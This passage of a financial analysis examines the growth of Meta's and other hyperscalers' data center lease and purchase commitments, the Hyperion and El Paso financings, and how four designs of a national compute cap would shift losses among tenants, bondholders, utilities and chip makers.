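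Customers' losses after a shutdown would depend on whether anyone else needed the power. Entergy expects other demand to grow. In February it applied to build two gas units not directly tied to Meta, and it also tried to buy a 1.26-gigawatt plant in Texas. A consultant's report found that the purchase could add $8 or more to the average customer's bill, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Concern about that cost later derailed the deal, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility's plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*.

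This demand could absorb the output of some of Meta's plants, but probably not all ten. Their combined 7,540 megawatts equals about two-thirds of Entergy's existing supply in Louisiana, based on figures in a 2025 news report carried by MarketBeat. A national cap would also cut electricity use at data centers in other states, so other utilities would be trying to sell surplus power at the same time as Entergy.

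### What the parish and the state stand to gain

Richland Parish (the Louisiana equivalent of a county) has about 20,000 people and depends heavily on farming. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* reported that one in five people in the region lives in poverty and that supporters called the project a "godsend". Foster Campbell, the commissioner whose district includes the parish, said before the 2025 vote that he was "one thousand percent" in favor, The Lens reported.

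When the state announced the campus in December 2024, it expected at least 500 permanent jobs and about 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Five hundred jobs would be a lot for a parish of that size, though some workers will live elsewhere. Meta has since enlarged its plans for the campus, and permanent employment may grow too. But the commission rejected the subpoena that would have required Meta to document its job figures.

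Construction brings money to the parish well before the campus opens, mainly through sales taxes on what builders and their workers buy. A finished site can also bring property taxes or negotiated payments in their place. A halt on construction would cut off the construction-period revenue almost at once, and local governments would face a budget shortfall if they had already committed the money to schools or roads.

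Louisiana has given up much of the tax it might have collected on the chips. A 2024 law rebates sales taxes on data center equipment for 20 years, with a possible 10-year extension. To qualify, a company must invest at least $200 million and create at least 50 jobs. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks for five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. The state's 5 percent sales tax on that amount would be about $7.5 billion, or $15 million for each of the 500 promised jobs.

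The rebate's real cost is probably much lower, because many states offer similar ones and Meta might have built elsewhere without it. If the state has already waived the tax on new chips, a compute cap that stopped Meta from installing them would cost the treasury little in sales tax. The state has more to lose if construction stops or the campus cuts jobs.

Louisiana's government also has a political stake in the project. Governor Jeff Landry joined Meta's president and Entergy's chief executive at the White House for the announcement of a pledge to protect electricity customers from data center costs, according to Earthjustice. If those customers later had to pay a large share of the costs, he would have to explain why the protections had failed.

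## How fast the financial commitments have grown

Meta's first-term rent at Hyperion, $12.3 billion, is about 3.5 percent of the total rent it has agreed to pay on uncommenced leases, which are signed leases whose terms have not begun, usually because the landlord is still building. The tenant discloses this rent in the notes to its accounts but doesn't yet count it as a liability. These notes show the largest companies' commitments to rent data center space, often years before it opens.

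### Meta's leases and purchases

Meta's uncommenced leases grew tenfold in eighteen months.

| End of | Uncommenced leases | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $35.3B | |
| June 2025 | $52.6B | $17.3B |
| September 2025 | $58.1B | $5.6B |
| December 2025 | $103.8B | $45.6B |
| March 2026 | $182.9B | $79.1B |
| June 2026 | $279.0B | $96.1B |
| September 2026 | $355.7B | $76.7B |

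The first three figures come from *Future Lease Payments*, on the data site opencapital.sh. The next two come from the notes *Leases* and *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in Meta's filings. The last two come from Meta's later quarterly reports, as cited by btw.media and the finance blogger Sean (2026) in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*.

Growth was fastest around the turn of the year, at more than 75 percent a quarter, and had slowed to 28 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Meta signed about $68 billion of leases in July alone, so all other changes that quarter added a net total of only about $9 billion. Meta may have signed more than $9 billion of other leases, because a lease drops out of the total when its term begins.

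The length of a lease affects these totals as much as the amount of space does. July's leases total $68 billion and run for 18 to 20 years. Over 19 years, that is about $3.6 billion a year, which would rent roughly 2.4 gigawatts at Hyperion's price. Hyperion has slightly less capacity, but it adds only $12.3 billion to the total because Meta committed to four years. On four-year terms, the July leases would have added about $14 billion.

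Meta also has non-cancelable commitments to buy things such as servers, energy and other companies' cloud computing. These are separate from the leases and even larger.

| End of | Purchase commitments | Part due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $237.7B | $47.7B |
| June 2026 | $349.3B | $81.7B |
| September 2026 | $454.5B | $121.4B |

*Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same September total. The June figure for payments due in 2027 comes from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Meta's filing.

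The amount Meta is due to pay in 2027 rose about two and a half times in six months. It now equals 93 percent of Meta's annual operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate, which was $32.8 billion for the quarter, or about $131 billion a year. The comparison is rough because it counts some services whose cost Meta already deducts when calculating cash flow, but it also leaves out rent and any contracts Meta signs later.

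Press reports in October put Meta's commitments at about $825 billion. This total combines the leases, the purchase commitments and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may not have to buy if the provider finds other customers.

金融界 also cites the strategist Larry McDonald, who said Meta's off-balance-sheet financing had grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion. McDonald seems to have compared leases alone in early 2025 with leases and purchases together in mid-2026. Leases alone grew about eightfold over that period, compared with the roughly seventeenfold growth his figures imply.

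### The other large builders

Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet also disclose their uncommenced leases. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) puts the total for these four companies and Meta at $231 billion for 2024 and $662 billion for 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) reported that the total had passed $700 billion by March 2026, and Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put it at $1.09 trillion in August. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts it at about $1.3 trillion by November.

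These totals rose by an average of about $108 billion a quarter in 2025 and $214 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. The companies were therefore signing leases about twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025. The pace did not clearly increase during 2026, since the totals rose by about $214 billion again in the latest quarter. That rise was about 20 percent, and the total would double in a year if that rate continued.

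| Company | Reuters' count, August 2026 | Sean's count, November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Oracle | $589B | About $653B | 11% |
| Meta | $279B | $356B | 28% |
| Amazon | $137B | $165B | 20% |
| Alphabet | $85B | $131B | 53% |
| Total | $1,090B | About $1,304B | 20% |

One company can change the total sharply in a single quarter. Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion between March and June 2026, according to 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*. The company had paused some leasing for much of 2025, but now plans to expand from about 12 gigawatts of data centers to more than 38 by 2032.

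Alphabet started from a much lower level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's uncommenced leases were $23.9 billion in mid-2025 and have since grown more than fivefold. Amazon's figure is harder to compare because it includes warehouses, offices and aircraft.

Oracle appears to have the most concentrated risk, according to Reuters. It had $260 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly seven times its recorded lease liabilities. Most of these leases run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle has warned that their lengths may not match those of its customers' contracts.

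The companies' purchase commitments are even harder to compare, because each company uses its own counting rules.

| Company | Purchase commitments, September 2026 | Amount counted when a contract's cost can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4B | The most it could owe, for multi-year contracts |
| Meta | $454.5B | The least it could owe |
| Amazon | $159.6B for property and equipment, $94.8B for energy, software and digital content | The least it could owe |

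Alphabet and Amazon count purchase commitments differently. If each signed a contract to buy between $10 billion and $30 billion of servers over several years, Alphabet would include $30 billion in its total and Amazon would include $10 billion. Alphabet's total also includes about $122 billion that is mostly open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. Microsoft doesn't publish a total.

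### Borrowing and the payments due in 2027

Borrowing is harder to add up than leases because private lenders don't have to publish their loans. In the markets that do have yearly figures, junk bond sales for US data centers more than quadrupled in 2026, while sales of bonds backed by data center rents and mortgages barely grew.

Meta's own borrowing has grown much more slowly than its lease and purchase commitments. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June, then fell to about $80.9 billion in September. During that last quarter, those commitments rose by a total of about $182 billion.

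Meta's debt figure also leaves out the $39.8 billion of borrowing planned or completed for Hyperion and El Paso, because separate companies own those campuses. According to a July 2026 ServerNews report, Nikkei found that the five companies' combined off-balance-sheet obligations had grown eightfold in four years to $1.65 trillion, more than the $1.35 trillion on their balance sheets. That is an average of 68 percent a year, close to the 70 percent annual growth that Epoch AI found in their capital spending.

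Signed contracts give some idea of how much money the companies will need in 2027. Besides Meta's $121.4 billion, Amazon owes $63.9 billion for property and equipment that year. Alphabet owes $213.4 billion within twelve months of September 2026. The companies will cover much of these payments from their own cash flow.

Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The investment bank TD Cowen expects Meta to sell shares or bonds for several years to pay for AI infrastructure. By late October 2026, Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, with a $60 billion plan behind the sale, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

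### New investors and larger holdings

Commitments can grow because new kinds of people and institutions take on exposure, or because existing holders take on more. The table gives an early large example for each kind of holder, though there may have been smaller deals before it.

| Date | New kind of holder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Infrastructure funds | Macquarie's funds invest in the developer Aligned |
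| August 2025 | A utility's other customers | Louisiana approves three gas plants for Meta |
| October 2025 | Bond managers lending to a campus vehicle | PIMCO and BlackRock buy Hyperion's bonds |
| October 2025 | Technology companies guaranteeing another company's rent | Google agrees to support Fluidstack's lease |
| July 2026 | State funds buying a large US developer | MGX and partners complete their purchase of Aligned |

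Much of the spread of financial commitments to new parties happened between August 2025 and July 2026, and the involvement of existing parties soon deepened. BlackRock went from lending at Hyperion to managing the funds that own 80 percent of El Paso. Entergy's customers in Louisiana were already exposed to a $4.4 billion project when the utility proposed another $15.1 billion of plants and lines for the same tenant.

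Insurers and bond funds limit how much they hold in any one company or industry, and some QTS investors had nearly reached their limits by November 2026. A borrower can then look for a new kind of investor, but that investor will often depend on the same tenant. Many more institutions now share the risk, but the five large builders still account for most of the promises behind these deals.

### Why the totals cannot be added

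Hyperion shows how one payment can be counted in several totals. Suppose a life insurer owns 1 percent of the bonds sold by Beignet, the Blue Owl funds' holding company. If Beignet repays its bonds in equal yearly installments starting in 2029, it will pay bondholders about $10 billion during Meta's first four-year lease, and about $100 million of that will go to the insurer.

That $100 million passes through three sets of accounts:

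1. Meta owes it to the Hyperion venture as part of its $12.3 billion in rent.
2. Beignet receives it through the venture and owes it to its bondholders.
3. The insurer expects to receive it as interest and repayment on its bonds.

Adding the three gives $300 million, but the insurer will receive only $100 million, and Meta will have paid it.

The same mistake is much larger for the whole deal. Adding Meta's $12.3 billion of first-term rent, Beignet's $27.3 billion of debt, and the same $27.3 billion as an asset of the investors who hold that debt gives $66.9 billion, although the investors lent only $27.3 billion. Including Meta's $28 billion value guarantee would raise the total to about $95 billion. But the guarantee on a building can come due only if Meta stops renting it, so Meta would never pay both the full guarantee and a full 20 years of rent.

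Cloud contracts cause similar overlaps. If Meta buys computing power from a cloud company that rents a data center to provide it, Meta includes the contract in its purchase commitments and the cloud company includes the rent in its leases. Part of Meta's payment will cover that rent, so adding the two commitments counts the rent twice.

#### Rent over many years is worth less than its total

Totals for leases that have not yet begun are undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next year. Once a lease begins, the company records its present value, the amount that, if invested then, would cover the payments as they fall due. Reuters therefore warns against adding the undiscounted total to a company's debt.

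At the end of 2025, Meta owed $33.5 billion of rent on operating leases already in force, the main type it uses, and recorded a present value of $25.2 billion, or 75 percent of the rent. Alphabet's *Leases* note gives $18.3 billion of rent and a present value of $16.0 billion, or 87 percent. Alphabet's leases had less time left to run, so discounting reduced their value less.

Discounting reduces the value of a lease more if the lease is long and starts later. If the $68 billion of leases Meta signed in July began in early 2028 and ran for 19 years at a level rent, their present value at signing would have been about $40 billion, or 59 percent of the total, at a 5 percent discount rate. Applying a range of 59 to 75 percent to all of Meta's leases that have not yet started gives a present value of roughly $210 billion to $270 billion, compared with $355.7 billion undiscounted.

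Discounting makes the commitments smaller but doesn't remove the growth. Even if the March 2025 leases were valued at their full $35.3 billion and the September 2026 leases at only 59 percent of their full amount, the value would still have grown about sixfold.

The reported total also leaves out rent for renewals that are likely but not "reasonably certain," which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70 percent. At a 60 percent chance of renewal, none of the extra rent counts. Hyperion's four-year lease keeps roughly $50 billion of possible rent out of the total, more than discounting would remove.

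#### Some promises are easier to leave

The totals also mix firm promises with conditional ones. Some of Microsoft's $329.1 billion in leases still depend on contract conditions, according to btw.media. In January 2026, Alphabet signed a power agreement that it expects to treat as a lease, with payments of $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If certain conditions aren't met, Alphabet would instead make a single payment of about $3.5 billion and take over the power plant equipment. Counting the full $9.9 billion as firm would therefore overstate Alphabet's minimum obligation.

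Even under a non-cancelable lease, the tenant may never owe rent if the landlord fails to finish the building. The lease total for a half-built campus is therefore based partly on the assumption that the landlord will finish it.

Contracts for computing power can be much shorter than leases on buildings. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the buyers in SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. HSBC estimated that these buyers pay $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. At those prices, a buyer of one gigawatt that gave notice would still owe about $5 billion to $12 billion, even if the deal's headline value counted many years of payments.

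Buyers pay heavily for this flexibility. CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt a year for contracts lasting three to six months, while the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Differences in chips and services may explain part of the gap. An AI developer that expected a compute cap might still choose the short contract, which would leave the owner of the computing equipment with more of the risk.

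### What would slow the growth

Rent payments will do little to reduce the lease commitments soon. The five companies have $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun. If those leases ran for an average of 15 years, the rent would be about $87 billion a year once they had all begun. At the 2026 pace, the companies were adding that much to the total every five or six weeks. The total of leases not yet begun could fall sooner, as buildings open, but the companies would still owe the rent.

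About 37 percent of Meta's purchase commitments and 49 percent of Amazon's commitments for property and equipment fall due by the end of 2027. If the companies stopped signing new contracts, these totals would fall sharply within two years, while most of the leases would remain.

The main technology inside a data center has a useful life of four to six years, according to Moody's. Epoch AI puts the price of servers and networks at $30 billion per gigawatt, so replacing them every five years would cost an average of $6 billion a year per gigawatt. A company has to spend that money just to keep an existing campus up to date, which leaves less for new ones. The end of a chip generation is also a natural time for a tenant to leave, because renewing the lease may mean buying new chips.

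Cancellations could slow growth more quickly, and tenants can also stop signing new leases. Microsoft did so in 2025 without a law or a financial crisis forcing it to, but the pause was temporary. In one quarter of 2026 it added $132.5 billion in commitments, more than all five companies together had added in an average quarter of 2025.

Developers that build for these tenants can build only as much as they can finance, which depends on debt markets. A developer has to pay for construction before it receives rent, so a signed lease is of little use if no one will lend against it. More refusals to lend like those of autumn 2026 would delay campuses and eventually lead to some leases being cancelled before they start.

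The richest tenants have ways to pay besides borrowing. Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares with its third-quarter results, which it could sell to raise money. If lenders refuse to finance more campuses, Meta can raise the money from shareholders, but a small developer with one tenant and a half-finished building usually can't.

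## Who would lose or gain money under a cap

The owner of a finished site could make money from a compute cap if it stopped competitors from building. Bondholders might notice no change for years if the site's tenant had promised to pay whatever happened. Investors in unfinished sites are the most likely to lose money.

The table shows how four designs of a national cap would likely affect each party if the cap lasted several years and the government paid no compensation.

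| Party | Halt on new sites | Size limit that exempts existing sites | Forced reduction at existing sites | Limit on training runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's shareholders | Mixed: growth stops, but space already rented becomes a bargain | Small loss: new capacity costs more | Lose: rent continues on idle space | Lose if profits depend on better models |
| Vehicle's owners | Gain at finished sites, lose at unfinished ones | Small gain | Lose when the tenant leaves | Lose if the tenant leaves |
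| Bondholders | Safe at finished sites, at risk at unfinished ones | Little change | Safe while the tenant's promises hold | Mostly safe, some risk at renewal |
| Chip lenders | Gain if the law also bans upgrades, otherwise may lose | Little change | Lose: idle chips earn nothing | Lose if the price of computing falls |
| Utilities | Lose profit on future plants | Build in more places | Safe until contracts end | Little change |
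| Chip makers | Lose sales for new sites, keep replacements | Small loss | Lose both kinds of sale | Lose some sales |

The effect on chip lenders would depend on whether the law let owners upgrade the chips at existing sites. If it did, a halt on new sites could make older chips lose value faster than before. Permission to use a gigawatt of power would be scarce, so owners would want to use it on the chips that do the most work per watt, and nobody could open a new building for the older ones. If the law also banned upgrades, as Senator Sanders's bill seems to, old chips would not have to compete with new ones and would hold their value much better.

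Chip makers would lose heavily from a halt even if replacements stayed legal. If owners replace their chips every five years, a supplier would need a year of replacement sales to five existing gigawatt campuses to make up for one cancelled campus of the same size.

Utilities that set minimum charges should still collect them after a forced reduction, but only if the company that signed the contract can pay. At Hyperion, that company is Laidley, a former Meta subsidiary. According to Earthjustice's *Motion for investigation of the new financial arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, Laidley now belongs to Beignet and is still the only signatory to the power contract. If a cap idled the campus, Entergy could be left trying to collect from a company whose main asset was no longer in use, unless Meta has separately guaranteed the payments.

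### What would happen at El Paso

Suppose Meta leaves its El Paso campus at the end of a lease term, when the guarantee threshold has fallen to $10 billion and bondholders are still owed $9.6 billion. Suppose also that the guarantee money goes to bondholders first. All the figures in the next table are assumptions or are calculated from them.

| Value of the campus | Does the guarantee hold? | Meta pays | Bondholders get | Owners get |
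|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6B, after a cap cuts demand | Yes | $4B | $9.6B | $0.4B |
| $6B, after a cap cuts demand | No | $0 | $6B | $0 |
| $15B, after a cap makes sites scarce | Yes, but nothing is due | $0 | $9.6B | $5.4B |

If the guarantee holds, Meta's shareholders bear almost all of the lenders' losses and could easily afford them. Four billion dollars is about eleven days of Meta's operating cash flow at its third-quarter rate. A national cap would probably reduce the value of Hyperion and Meta's other campuses at once, so the total cost could be several times larger.

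The $15 billion case is less likely to play out as the table suggests, because Meta would probably renew its lease on a campus that had become so valuable. The law firm Clifford Chance, which advised on the Hyperion financing, recommends that rent in extension periods keep rising by the same fixed percentage rather than reset to the market rate. The firm's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that fixed increases make the income easier to predict, which helps the bond's rating.

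If El Paso's lease follows that advice, Meta could keep renewing at the old rent until about 2048. Meta's shareholders would receive most of the gain from scarcity, as cheap space, and BlackRock's funds would wait twenty years for their share. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, described the value of these ventures as "flexibility to evaluate every four years what our ongoing compute needs are", according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. A cap would make that flexibility more valuable, since Meta could stay if space became scarce and leave if it didn't.

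### Whether a government order would trigger the guarantee

Meta's public descriptions of its guarantees leave room for dispute about when it would have to pay. For Hyperion, Meta wrote in its quarterly filing that a payment could arise "if we decide to terminate or not renew a lease" and other conditions hold. When it announced the deal, Meta described a payment after "a non-renewal or termination of a lease", without limiting this to terminations or non-renewals Meta chose. For El Paso, Meta mentioned only "certain conditions".

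Those differences would hardly matter under a limit on training runs. Meta could still use the campus, so letting the lease lapse would be its own decision, and the guarantee would most likely apply. The same is true of a partial reduction.

It is harder to say who would lose money if the government ordered the whole campus closed in the middle of a lease. Meta could argue that the guarantee doesn't apply because the government ended the lease. The bondholders would answer that the guarantee exists to protect them when the campus loses value. The full contracts may settle the question, but Meta hasn't published them.

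American courts sometimes excuse a tenant from paying rent when a government order destroys the whole purpose of a lease, but they are much less willing to do so if the tenant can still put the property to some lawful use. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer stopped paying rent after the federal government restricted sales of new cars during the Second World War. The landlord had offered to lower the rent and allow other uses of the premises. California's Supreme Court held that the dealer still owed the rent, because the premises kept much of their value and the dealer could have foreseen the risk.

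A campus under a training limit would be in much the same position as that dealership. Meta could still run finished models there, and after years of public proposals for compute caps, it could hardly argue that a cap was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument for getting out of the lease after a complete shutdown, though the lease can assign even that risk to the tenant.

Bondholders are most at risk before a campus opens. According to Zhitong Finance's *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center*, the rating agency S&P warned that Meta can end the El Paso lease without penalty if a serious disaster delays the campus by more than 18 months, and that bondholders have no direct claim on the project's physical assets. The contract may treat a legal halt differently from a disaster. If it treats them alike, a one-year halt like New York's would be too short to let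 Meta end the lease, but the federal moratorium, which has no end date, could easily last long enough.

Leaving "without penalty" might also mean not paying on the guarantee. The second row of the table would then be optimistic, since the investors would be left with a half-built campus that nobody could legally finish and whatever money the builders hadn't spent.

Insurance would help very little. The El Paso bonds total $12.55 billion and yield 7.534 percent, so interest comes to roughly $945 million a year. The project is insured for $218 million of rent lost to construction delays, which is less than three months of interest. Such policies usually pay only for delays caused by physical damage, not by a court order or a new law.

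Investors asked for about one percentage point more interest at El Paso than at Hyperion. Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) attributes the increase to the large supply of AI debt and to investors wanting more protection against project risks. The extra interest comes to about $120 million a year, but the price doesn't show how much of that, if any, compensates investors for the risk of a cap.

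### Leases that oblige the tenant to pay regardless

A "hell-or-high-water" clause obliges a tenant to pay rent whatever happens to the property. Lenders like these clauses because they make rent much like a bond payment. The clauses often appear in triple-net leases, under which the tenant also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance.

Clifford Chance calls a tenant's right to end the lease for convenience a "non-starter" for a rated bond. It advises landlords to allow termination, if at all, only after a serious failure by the landlord or a prolonged force majeure event, and to charge a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. Even a lease written to satisfy lenders may therefore let the tenant leave after prolonged force majeure, and a government order is a standard example.

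Power problems at Project Jupiter, Oracle's New Mexico campus, are already testing such a clause. *$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms* (Mark, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle can't terminate the lease and must find power for the site itself. State regulators have repeatedly rejected a 17-mile gas pipeline that would supply the campus's fuel cells. Economía Digital's *Oracle tendrá que pagar por un centro de datos sin electricidad* (2026) reports that Oracle could have to bear the costs without a secure supply of electricity.

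A government decision may stop a huge campus from computing while its tenant still owes rent. A cap would have nearly the same effect. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, although the New Mexico campus isn't due to open until 2028. Oracle said the notice doesn't mean it is leaving, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

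The notice probably means that the clause has exceptions or that Oracle hopes to negotiate. Lenders evidently don't regard the rent as certain. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that traders were quoting the $18 billion of loans behind the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, or $1.6 billion to $2 billion below face value. Part of the discount must reflect the risk that Oracle couldn't pay even if the clause required it to, since S&P has cut its rating to one step above junk.

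Contracts for computing power usually protect the seller less. CoreWeave describes 98 percent of its revenue as take-or-pay, meaning customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it. But Cape Fear Advisors points out that customers owe payment only for capacity CoreWeave makes available. A training limit would leave that capacity available, but an order to switch servers off might leave CoreWeave with nothing to sell.

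CoreWeave's filed contracts also let customers leave after long delays. OpenAI can cancel an order if force majeure delays it by 30 days, and can reclaim any prepaid fees that CoreWeave hasn't yet earned. CoreWeave has a right to leave some of its own sites, but it rents many buildings for 12 to 15 years, while its longer customer contracts last four or five. In a shutdown, it could lose its customers and still owe rent.

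Some chip lenders are better protected than CoreWeave's. SpaceX leases chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and each quarter it pays a twentieth of the financed cost plus a fixed rate. It reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. The leasing company's lenders therefore rely on SpaceX's credit, while CoreWeave's lenders also need CoreWeave to deliver the computing service.

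CoreWeave expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, which Bloomberg reports at about $4.5 billion and which is backed by chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent in late November. Lenders seem to be pricing the loan as if it were nearly as safe as lending to Meta, but Meta's filed agreement with CoreWeave requires Meta to pay only for services it receives. If the new contract works the same way, an order to cut computing could reduce Meta's payments, a risk for which the interest rate barely compensates lenders.

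### How a change-of-law clause could divide the loss

A change-of-law clause sets out in advance who pays if a new law makes a contract more expensive or impossible to perform. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that these clauses are becoming more detailed. It describes clauses that divide the costs of new rules and set out how the parties will approve compliance spending. It also reports that negotiators are avoiding broad termination rights.

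No published campus lease contains a clause written for a compute cap, but Clifford Chance's advice on grid power cuts offers a model. The firm recommends reducing rent proportionally, up to a limit, with no right to terminate. Alternatively, the tenant could pay full rent and receive a credit only from cash left after the lenders have been paid.

A hypothetical campus collects $1 billion a year in rent, of which $800 million goes to lenders and $200 million to owners. A new law cuts its usable power by 40 percent.

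| Clause | Tenant pays, after credits | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent due regardless | $1,000M | $800M | $200M |
| Rent falls in proportion | $600M | $600M | $0 |
| Rent falls by at most 15 percent | $850M | $800M | $50M |
| Credit paid only after lenders | $800M | $800M | $0 |
| Tenant terminates | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Depending on the lease clause, the same law costs the tenant between nothing and $400 million in wasted rent. Lenders lose money under only two of the five clauses. The clause is therefore a better guide than the size of the loan to who would lose money from a forced reduction.

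### Why existing sites might gain

Owners of existing campuses could gain from scarcity under a cap. They have already paid for nearly everything, and electricity is a small part of the total cost. If a halt on new sites raised the price of computing by 20 percent, almost all of the extra revenue would be profit, earned without further investment. Demand could keep rising every year while supply stayed fixed.

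Buyers already pay a lot for capacity they can use immediately. CoreWeave now charges $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on four- or five-year contracts, and its short contracts still cost far more. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, attributed its prices to "a strong pricing environment". Some of the difference pays for flexibility, but prices were this high even in a year when companies were building as fast as they could. A halt would make available capacity scarcer.

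New York's taxi licenses show how large the gain can be. The city limited the number of these licenses, called medallions, in 1937, when each cost $10. By 2014 some were selling for more than $1 million. The owners' gain came from holding one of a fixed number of permits in a growing city, rather than from improving their taxis.

But the medallion boom ended when Uber and Lyft, whose drivers didn't need medallions, gave passengers many more cars. By 2018 some medallions were selling for less than $200,000, and several credit unions that had lent against them failed. A cap creates lasting scarcity only if it covers the substitutes. If one country stopped building campuses and its neighbors didn't, much of the work would move abroad, and campus owners at home would gain far less than they had hoped.

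Under a size limit, developers could build many small sites instead of one large one. Suppose splitting a gigawatt this way adds 15 percent to the $14 billion cost of everything except the chips. An exempt campus would then have an advantage of about $2.1 billion for work that small sites can handle. The advantage can't be larger, because customers would then pay for small sites instead. It could be much larger for training runs that need too many chips in one place for a small site.

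Fishing quotas are a better comparison for a forced reduction. A quota commonly gives its holder a share of the total permitted catch. When regulators lower the total, every holder lands fewer fish but may get a higher price for each one. If all sites have to cut their computing by a fraction c, revenue holds steady only if the price rises by:

1 / (1 − c) − 1

To keep revenue unchanged, sellers of computing would need prices to rise 11 percent after a 10 percent cut in the amount they sell, 43 percent after a 30 percent cut, and 100 percent after a 50 percent cut. A modest cut across a whole market could raise prices enough to leave them no worse off. Meta would benefit less from higher prices because it uses most of its computing for its own products, and it would have less computing for them.

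### Why exempt sites might still lose

Buyers of data center companies pay for future buildings as well as existing ones, as the buyers of Aligned did. Consider a hypothetical developer worth $10 billion, of which $6 billion is for its finished sites and $4 billion is for its plans. A halt would make the plans worthless, and the finished sites would have to rise in value by two-thirds to make up for the loss. If they rose by 20 percent, the company would still be worth 28 percent less than before.

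Real companies can depend even more on growth. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of power in use at the end of June 2026 and about 4.2 gigawatts under contract in August, according to Global Data Center Hub. Nearly two-thirds of its contracted power was not yet in use.

A cap could also make investors nervous about the sites it exempted, because the government might change its mind after an election or an accident. Suppose a finished site earns $1 billion a year for 20 years. At a required return of 8 percent, it is worth $9.8 billion. If scarcity raises its income by 15 percent but investors now require 10 percent, the two effects cancel out and the site is still worth $9.8 billion.

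The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for an investor who owns one finished campus, has no plans for another and can soon charge a new rent. Very few big investors fit that description. Blue Owl's funds come fairly close, because their Hyperion venture doesn't depend on Meta's plan to expand the campus. But its buildings won't be ready until 2029, and Meta can keep renewing its lease. If a halt came in 2027, most of the campuses financed in this wave of borrowing would be unfinished, including Hyperion and El Paso.

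### How far training sites could earn their keep

A limit on training runs would still let these campuses run finished models, and most could technically switch with ease. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on a single calculation, with very fast connections between them, while running a finished model for a customer usually takes far fewer. The owner would have overpaid for the network, but the chips would still work. A remote location wouldn't matter much either, because a language model's reply takes seconds to write and only a small fraction of a second to travel.

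At today's prices, a gigawatt campus could earn more than twice its yearly cost. CoreWeave's rates on longer contracts imply revenue of $20 billion to $25 billion a year per gigawatt, while Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a campus at about $8.5 billion. If revenue of $22.5 billion is typical, the price of computing could fall by 62 percent before a campus stopped covering its costs. Older contracts leave far less room, because some of them pay less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

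Prices would fall, however, because the operators of every training site would be looking for new work at once. If half of all AI computing goes to training runs that the law would ban, and all of it moves to running models, the capacity for running models would double. How far the price falls would depend on how much more computing customers buy when it gets cheaper.

| Extra use when the price falls 10 percent | New price, compared with the old | Yearly revenue per gigawatt |
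|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | 25 percent | $5.6B |
| About 11 percent | 50 percent | $11.3B |
| About 23 percent | 71 percent | $15.9B |

The campus covers its full costs in the second and third cases. In the first it doesn't, but its income of $5.6 billion is still many times its electricity bill, so the owner would keep it running and pay lenders what it could. So far, customers have used much more AI as it got cheaper, which suggests the lower rows are more likely. But they were also getting better models every few months, and a training limit would slow that improvement.

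The losses would also depend on how the law defines training. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing in this process is the same as running a finished model. If the law counted that computing as training, more capacity would lose its intended use.

Tenants would adapt at different speeds. Meta expects its El Paso campus to advance its models and support "enhancements to the core business", which is mostly advertising, so it has a use for the campus that doesn't depend on new training runs. A company that mainly sells access to the newest model would be at greater risk. If nobody could train beyond a fixed limit, competitors would catch up with the leaders, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for any one company's model. Prices for AI services would gradually fall toward the cost of the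 computing they use.

A compute cap would move profit from AI developers to the owners of chips and buildings. MGX owns shares in AI developers and part of Aligned, a data center company, so it could lose money on the developers and recover some of it through Aligned.

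## Whether financial losses turn into political opposition

People who stand to lose money from a law don't always organize against it, and governments don't always listen when they do. Both facts are relevant to the claim that each additional year of campus building makes a compute cap harder to adopt.

### The argument in five premises

Written out step by step, the claim depends on five premises:

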